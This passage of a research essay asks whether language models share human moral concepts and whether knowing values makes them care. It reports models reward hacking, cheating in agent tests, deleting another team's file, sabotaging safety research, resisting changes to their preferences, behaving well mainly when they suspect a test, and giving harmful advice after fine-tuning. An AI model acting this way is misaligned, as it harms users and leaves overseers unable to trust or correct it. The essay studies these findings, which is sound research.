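The pattern appeared early in training. Before training, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than guessing. After 5,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.34 and the probes were right 97 percent of the time. The cosine then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000, as the categories became slightly more distinct.

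Reblitz-Richardson also tried dilemmas that set two categories against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The directions for care and authority explained part of the direction for dilemmas of this kind, but across all the dilemmas, the directions for the two relevant categories explained only about 12 percent of the dilemma direction. Much of the rest may come from writing style, since the dilemmas, unlike the other sentences, read like little stories.

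These results warrant caution. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but learned from only 64 sentences, so many different directions could have separated the sentences. The directions in the later layers were fairly stable when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the same sentences, but much less so with new ones. Directions based on 30 scenes that psychologists had written for another purpose had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions for the same category. Directions for two *different* categories were usually more alike than that if they came from the same set of sentences. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few scenes, but what looks like the model's direction for loyalty depends a lot on which examples of loyalty one picks.

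All three models also came from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, and learned from similar text. The comparison with non-moral concepts and the record of training cover only the smallest model. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, so the six directions may have something in common because of the sentences' emotional charge rather than their moral content. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility but did not test it.

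### Do the categories fit together as they do for people?

Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division in any of the three models. Care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable.

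However, the test could hardly have succeeded. Six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck. In the smallest model, it never ranked higher than fourth.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) seem at first to disagree. They report that models represent these categories "in a manner that aligns with human judgments". They studied 14 models from four families, some much larger than any Reblitz-Richardson tested, and used about 200 short scenes for each of five categories, leaving out liberty. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by category and checked whether, for example, posts about care lay further along a model's care direction than posts without moral content.

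In every base model, the scores separated posts about each moral category from posts without moral content, but often only slightly. If you picked one post about loyalty and one without moral content at random, the loyalty post would score higher about 56 percent of the time in a typical base model, where chance is 50 percent. For authority, the strongest category, the figure was 61 percent. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they slightly overstate the models' performance.

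The alignment with human judgment that Yu and colleagues report concerns which posts belong to a category. The categories themselves didn't form the predicted groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as predicted, but in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was separate from the other categories.

The two studies agree on the main point. They disagree about details such as whether care and sanctity belong together, but their different methods could easily explain that. Reblitz-Richardson compared each moral sentence with a matched neutral one, which keeps whatever all moral sentences have in common. Yu and colleagues mapped the arrangement of the categories by comparing them with one another, which removes most of what the categories share. Their use of Reddit posts may also matter, because complaints about unfair bosses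 are probably more common there than in sentences written to illustrate fairness.

Yu and colleagues' scenes provide some evidence against the idea that emotional tone alone explains the results. On average, the loyalty scenes were more positive in tone than scenes about breaches of ordinary convention, while the authority scenes were more negative, so the moral categories didn't all differ from convention in the same way. The researchers also added the directions to the models' activity and measured how the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values changed. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted steadily with the size of the change, which suggests that the directions are more than correlations found by a probe.

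A model might resemble people without showing the predicted groups. Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others, who found that moral concerns cluster quite differently in different societies. The two-group division may describe Western respondents better than humanity as a whole.

### Whose values?

If people disagree about how moral concerns fit together, it matters which people a model learned from. Farid and colleagues put moral questions to 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Their fairest comparison used dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged themselves, so it didn't depend on translation. The models' scores are below, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the local majority.

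| Language | Agreement with local judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These scores can't show whether the models have English speakers' values or are just worse at Hindi. Someone with a poor grasp of a language will misjudge dilemmas in it whatever their values are.

Other results from the same study give a little evidence that the models have one broad style of moral reasoning, which they express in different languages, rather than a separate morality for each. The best-performing model's explanations appealed mostly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where they appealed more often to duty. The researchers also checked whether the values of the people who had judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the values did, and concern for care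 didn't predict the choices in any of the six languages.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country would. The models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Even with an optimised prompt, they were almost twice as far.

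The size of the gap may be partly an artefact of comparing a model's single answer with a country's average. People in a country disagree, so their average rarely lies near the end of a scale, while a model can easily pick an extreme. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different kind of gap. When models answered on behalf of different countries, their answers clustered near the middle of the scale and differed markedly from what people in those countries had said. Farid and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mohammadi and others, which compared models with global values surveys and found that they still matched Western countries better than non-Western ones.

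Models may learn more about national differences than their answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' internal representations of 43 countries with people's answers to the World Values Survey on topics such as family, religion and trust. People in countries that a model represented as similar tended to give similar answers, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.52. Part of this match could come from what the model learned about geography and history, since neighbouring countries often share a religion. Still, it suggests that models learn something about many peoples' values from text, even if their own answers resemble those of only some peoples.

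Survey results of this kind depend heavily on how one asks. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material to a moral question changed models' judgments by 30 percent or more in some cases. Psychologists have found that irrelevant things can affect people's moral judgments too, even the smell of cinnamon rolls. This sensitivity makes the models more human in one way, but it also makes their values harder to identify.

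### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued that models' preferences are more orderly than such results suggest. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them choose one from each, presenting each pair in both orders.

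To see whether the choices fitted together, the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the bell curve's running total, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* 84 percent of the time. A model whose preferences made no sense would not fit any set of utilities. For example, it might prefer a parrot to a horse, a horse to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot.

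The preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities of capable models also resembled one another more than those of weak models did. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. Companies also train their chatbots in similar ways to be helpful and inoffensive, which could have the same effect. Under either explanation, the agreement comes from training and gives no reason to think that intelligence alone leads to these preferences.

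Some of the shared tendencies are welcome, such as the more capable models' stronger opposition to gaining power by force. But these models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, and some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

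The researchers inferred this rate, which never appeared in the model's answers, by asking about different numbers of lives and fitting a curve for each country, in which saving *N* lives has a utility of *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, saving ten American lives then has the same utility as saving one Japanese life. Very few people can have written that they would make this trade, so a model can learn from human text and still end up with a ranking that almost nobody holds.

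Khan and colleagues doubted that the ranking was real. They gave GPT-4o a similar choice between lives in 11 countries, first on a scale that forced it to lean one way and then on one with a neutral option. It favoured some countries over others on the first scale, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but chose the neutral option for every pair on the second.

This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't make the original result meaningless. A person who insists that all lives are equal may still show a consistent bias when forced to choose, and a chatbot's training could easily have taught it to give the neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. The forced choices show a bias, but the neutral answers suggest that it disappears when the model has an acceptable way to avoid choosing, so it seems wrong to call it a settled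 view about the worth of Americans.

Newer models' choices are also orderly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. However, offering the models outcomes they preferred didn't make them work any better.

However, it doesn't extend to every kind of question about what people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a particular person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for getting the clock instead of the lamp. The models' estimates failed tests like this so badly that no single set of utilities could summarise them.

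### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have used one method to measure whether models are as similar in their moral concepts as in their concepts of number and matter. The existing results can't be combined to answer this, because Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.26 describes how moral categories relate to each other inside one model, while Mazeika and colleagues compared the choices of different models and Štefánik and colleagues compared the number vectors of different models. The closest attempt may be *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which used the same method to compare models on groups of words for people, nature and time.

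A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to design:

1. Choose 200 moral concepts (such as betrayal and mercy), 200 numerical ones (such as prime and half) and 200 physical ones (such as mass and heat).
2. Record how models from several developers represent each concept, and calculate the mutual nearest-neighbour score separately for each list. With ten neighbours, chance would be 10/199, or about 0.05, for all three.
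3. Use unrelated words to learn a translation from one model's representations to another's, and test how well it works on each list.
4. Train new models from scratch on text with some of its content removed, and repeat the measurements.

The researchers would need to match the lists for how common and how concrete their words are. Networks agree more closely about common words than rare ones, and *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that the match between models and people depends critically on how concrete a word is. A list containing "stone" would therefore score higher than one containing "mercy" for reasons unrelated to morality. "Momentum" would be a fairer comparison because it is also abstract. Emotional tone is harder to match, because hardly any numbers have one, so the researchers would have to measure its effect among the moral words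 and adjust for it.

The third step would go beyond similarity and test whether one model's direction for a concept also works in another model. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) describes how a simple translation can carry such a direction into a second model and change that model's behaviour. If directions for heat and mass carried over well and directions for mercy did not, that would be good evidence that models share physical concepts more fully than moral ones.

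The fourth step matters most because even a perfect match on all three lists would not show where the agreement came from. Fu and colleagues did something similar for numbers when they scrambled parts of the training text. For morality, researchers could train one model on text without any passages containing words such as "unfair", "guilty" or "ought", a second on text with the same amount deleted at random, and a third on text without passages about physics.

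Because the moral model would have been trained without the word "unfair", researchers would need to test it with plain descriptions of events. One set might describe a worker who gets half as much as a colleague for the same work, or a child who gets no cake when the others do. Another would describe unequal results that most people accept, such as a faster runner winning a race. If the model represented the unfair scenes as similar to each other and different from the rest, it would have formed something like the category of unfairness without the word.

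Removing everything that teaches morality would be much harder. A text can show that people resent unfairness without using any moral vocabulary, for example by describing a worker who quits or a child who cries after being treated unfairly. A stricter version of the experiment would also remove these reactions, but it might leave little except manuals and weather reports. It would be more sensible to remove moral content in stages and see when the category disappears.

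Models trained on old text offer a cheaper test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with training cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. If values depend more on the source text than arithmetic does, a model from 1900 should agree with a modern one much more about numbers than about obedience or women's rights. Physics should fall in between, since writers in 1900 knew about mass and heat but not quantum mechanics. The models trained on old text are small and their training text is limited, so the modern model would have to be equally small. The questions would also have to make sense in both periods. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) already provides some, with 12 moral questions chosen from about 420 candidates for a model trained on text from before 1930.

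If a model trained on text without moral words could still distinguish unfair scenes from fair ones, unfairness would look like a natural abstraction for anyone who studies humans, because it helps predict things like which workers will quit or which children will cry. That would be a more interesting result than finding that a model can repeat what people have said about fairness. It would still leave open whether a species that had never met us would have the concept, because the text would be about humans.

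## Does knowing what people value make a machine care about it?

Suppose a language model can tell fair treatment from unfair in every case anyone has tried, and can explain why an underpaid worker quits. It then shares the human concept of unfairness about as fully as a mind can without caring about fairness. Most people who think an act is unfair would rather not do it, but the model may not have that preference. Philosophers disagree about whether even people must be motivated by their moral judgements.

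### The amoralist

Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. They accept that a stronger motive may override this one, but say that someone with no such motive doesn't really think the act is wrong. Externalists hold that the motive comes from something separate from the judgment, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people have and a few may lack.

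The test case is the amoralist, who agrees that it is wrong to rob his neighbour but doesn't see why that should stop him, and robs him. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can easily imagine such a person, so internalism must be false. Internalists can reply that the amoralist says "wrong" but means only "what other people call wrong". R. M. Hare pointed out in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words this way, as if in inverted commas.

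Brink could reply that the amoralist applies the word correctly to every case, including new ones. Michael Smith (1994) compared him to someone blind from birth who can name the colour of anything correctly by using a device. Philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered colour words, so correct use can't settle the argument. Ordinary opinion seems to favour the externalists. Shaun Nichols (2002) described to students a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most of them thought the man really understood that it was wrong.

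A language model fits Hare's description almost literally, since it learned the word "wrong" by predicting when people would use it. An externalist can allow that the model makes real moral judgements, but would expect any motive to act on them to come from something else, presumably its training. An internalist would say that if the model has no motive to avoid what it calls wrong, it is only predicting our judgements, but that conclusion wouldn't make it any safer. Internalism would be reassuring only if we could tell that a machine's moral judgements were sincere without looking at how it acts, and nobody knows how to do that.

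### Helping and looking helpful

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth describes how a machine might come to act on human values without any special effort by its makers. He starts with a program that simulates every molecule of some human beings. The program contains all the information about their values, but it is hard to say which part represents those values, just as it is hard to say which part of a simulated forest represents a tree. Trees are easier to find in neural networks, where a few units, or one direction in the network's activity, often respond to them. Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict would also have a simple representation of human values, though he has since said he is confident only about the inputs to those values.

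People could then train the network further by rewarding behaviour they approve of. The easiest way for it to earn the reward might be to use the representation it already has of what people value. But approval is only a proxy for what people value, an imperfect substitute that they can measure, and the network might learn to pursue approval instead.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers from a chatbot and reward whichever looks more helpful. That answer really is more helpful in all but 100 pairs. In one of those 100, a user has asked for help with a spreadsheet. One answer confidently gives a formula that gets the March total wrong, while the other correctly points out that a column is missing. The raters don't run the formula, so they prefer the confident answer.

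| What the model aims for | Rewards from the 900 ordinary pairs | Rewards from the 100 misleading pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that help | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Answers that look helpful to raters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Training therefore favours a model that aims to look helpful, even if it can identify the answer that would help. If the raters had made their 100 mistakes at random, perhaps because they were tired, there would have been no pattern to learn, and aiming to help would have been the best policy.

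Wentworth's hope depends on feedback that is good enough to favour helping over cruder aims, such as writing the longest answer, but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong. About two misleading pairs in 20 would look like noise, but about 10,000 in 100,000 would form a pattern that is hard to miss. Wentworth admitted that feedback meeting both conditions might not exist. Detailed knowledge of people doesn't help here, because a network trained on many advertisements and exam answers can already predict fairly well what impresses them.

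In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on feedback that rewarded convincing answers, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that the network would have a simple representation of human values and, if it did, a 10 to 20 percent chance that training would attach its behaviour to that representation. Together, these estimates give about a 10 percent chance overall. He roughly halved that figure for the long term, when the first well-behaved AI would have to help design its successors. He thought the most likely failure was a system that training had shaped to look as if it were working.

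One reviewer of the post thought 10 percent was much too high. The reviewer argued that "human values" might mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, but nobody could recognise examples of that, or it might mean whatever people mean by the phrase, which is a contradictory mess. The reviewer wouldn't want to live with an AI that pursued "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, and expected such an AI to make a show of virtue without doing much good. Another reviewer thought that natural abstractions could reduce the need for feedback but not eliminate it, so flawed feedback would still cause trouble.

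Others consider Wentworth too pessimistic. The discussion of *Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* includes the view that systems trained on human-made data could become very powerful and stay reasonably safe, even if nobody could aim them at an exact goal. The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, is fairly convinced that AI systems are already coming to do what their makers intend, and describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive". Their niceness is weaker evidence for alignment by default than it sounds, because companies worked hard to produce it.

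Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction basically failed. He seems to think shared concepts are nearly necessary for a good outcome, but far from enough to guarantee one.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

A small amount of training can also undo a chatbot's good behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave the finished GPT-4o model a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

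The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 percent on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave almost none on the selected questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

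*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the assistant letting the user down, since insecure code alone didn't produce it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice for the same questions had no such effect. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on a model having learned to refuse harmful requests. It also appeared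 when the researchers supplied no bad answers and instead gave a model higher scores for its own wrong answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models. Models trained on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security gave harmful answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 percent for models trained on good advice about the same subjects.

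### Why the broad change is easier to learn

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They picked out features that had become more active after the bad training, then added or subtracted each one while the model answered questions. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

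Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that training models on different kinds of bad examples changes them internally in similar ways. They identified a direction in the activations of one misaligned model. Removing it from models trained on other kinds of bad advice made them much less harmful too.

A model that learned to give bad advice only about medicine would need to learn both to do harm and to stop when the subject changed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a study by Soligo's group which found that doing harm in general is easier to learn because it is a more efficient and more stable solution. Roughly, it fits the examples with a smaller change to the network and is less affected by small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules on one model, but none produced a version that learned risky financial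 advice just as well and behaved better on other subjects.

This resembles Minsky's claim that a search reaches simple processes first, except that what counts as simple here depends on what the model has already learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all of the model's training data. They varied how much of the original data showed the bad version of various tasks, then trained the model to do one task badly. For a hard task, the bad behavior spread further when the model had seen more bad versions earlier, with the ratio of bad behavior elsewhere to bad behavior on the task itself rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. The earlier data made little difference for an easy task.

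In real models, the material for a villainous character probably comes from human stories. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model had written from the same content did. So even if the character comes from these stories, they don't explain why a model starts to play it.

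### One concept of bad conduct, or several?

The simplest reading of these experiments is that the models have a broad, human-like concept of bad conduct. A hidden security hole, wrong advice about brakes and a bank robbery have little in common except that people would condemn them. Further support came in 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to other misconduct, including sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. As with the educational code, the models learned the same conduct, but in a context that made it acceptable.

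Some kinds of misconduct also require knowing what people value. Someone who gets all 20 answers wrong on a true-or-false test almost certainly knows the subject, since guessing would produce that score less than once in a million attempts. The misaligned models are much less consistent, but their answers are too pointedly harmful to be random errors.

Other results suggest several overlapping concepts of wrongdoing rather than one. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 sets of examples. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways. In one of Vetter's models, adding one feature produced boasts about ruling the world, another produced rules for how men and women should behave, and a third produced calls for a mass movement. These features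 seem to represent different kinds of villain.

Some of the effect may have little to do with morality. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people posted to an online chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, perhaps because any extra training can weaken what a model learned earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results are also sensitive to trivial properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on response length.

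The evidence is stronger that a model can use whatever concepts of bad conduct it has either to avoid such conduct or to produce it. In Vetter's experiments, adding a single feature to a well-behaved model raised its rate of harmful answers to 62 percent, and subtracting one from a misaligned model could cut the rate to about 1 percent. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues corrected the behavior of a model trained on insecure code with only 200 good examples. Even if response length explains some of that speed, the model is unlikely to have relearned what harm is from so few examples. It presumably had the concept throughout, and training changed how the concept affected its behavior.

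A misaligned model of this kind is closer to Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good", than to an amoralist, who would be indifferent to what people condemn. Knowing what people value makes both responses possible for a machine that learns from human text.

### Does a cheating model know that it is cheating?

Researchers produced emergent misalignment on purpose, with unusual training data. A more ordinary test is to give AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) a chance to cheat. The safety company Gray Swan began publishing such tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up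 space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using.

All these models learned from vast amounts of human text, so differences in how well they understand cheating are unlikely to explain a nearly eightyfold difference in how often they do it. Models from the same company differ too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. The figures are rough, with a margin of error for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but that can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Skill might explain some of it. A weaker agent has more to gain from cheating if it can't finish the task honestly, and it may not notice that a file belongs to someone else.

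*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks at whether models recognise what they are doing. It describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden code by breaking into some computer systems while leaving others alone. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model tried to at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

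When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself.

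A model that believes an action is allowed may have misapplied the concept of cheating. A model that makes exceptions for itself is doing something people do too. A model that identifies a step as cheating and takes it anyway looks most like the amoralist, though an internalist could say that it had some motivation not to cheat but a stronger aim outweighed it. Models' later answers are also poor evidence of what they recognised at the time, since a model might learn to excuse itself for the same reason it learns to look helpful.

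*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. Vaid controlled what the agents knew about a cheat. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat if it was labeled as having passed. Fewer did if it was labeled as having failed, so the agents must have taken the label into account, but most still copied it.

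### Training on written principles

Companies can also use a model's knowledge of values to change its conduct. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, which works in four steps:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful response.
2. It criticises its answer in the light of a written principle, such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it.
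3. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. A model compares further pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmfulness in the next round of training.

People who compared the results rated the model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. The method works only because the model already has the concepts the principles use. It resembles what Wentworth hoped for, except that people choose the concepts that guide the model's behaviour, rather than leaving it to infer them from what people approve of.

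A later experiment tested how models behave in situations that encourage deception. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a set of written principles, such as not deceiving people or acting behind their backs, and to reason about them before acting. Across a wide range of tests, o3 secretly broke the rules in 13 percent of runs before the training and 0.4 percent after it, while o4-mini's rate fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent.

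Descriptions of good conduct can improve a model's behavior even without explicit principles. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's original training data, and its rate of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Stories about villains seem to have the opposite effect.

These large changes in conduct are good evidence that training can make a model act on values it already understands, but they don't fully establish which values it is acting on. In Schoen's experiment, the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and models broke the rules less often when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested, just as the chatbot in the spreadsheet example gives answers that please its raters.

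To tell whether a model cares about honesty or only knows that people value it, researchers would need situations in which honesty puts the model at a disadvantage and nothing suggests that anyone is checking. A model that stayed honest in those situations would care about honesty at least in the sense that a thermostat has a goal, whether or not it felt anything. But such situations become harder to design as models get better at recognising tests.
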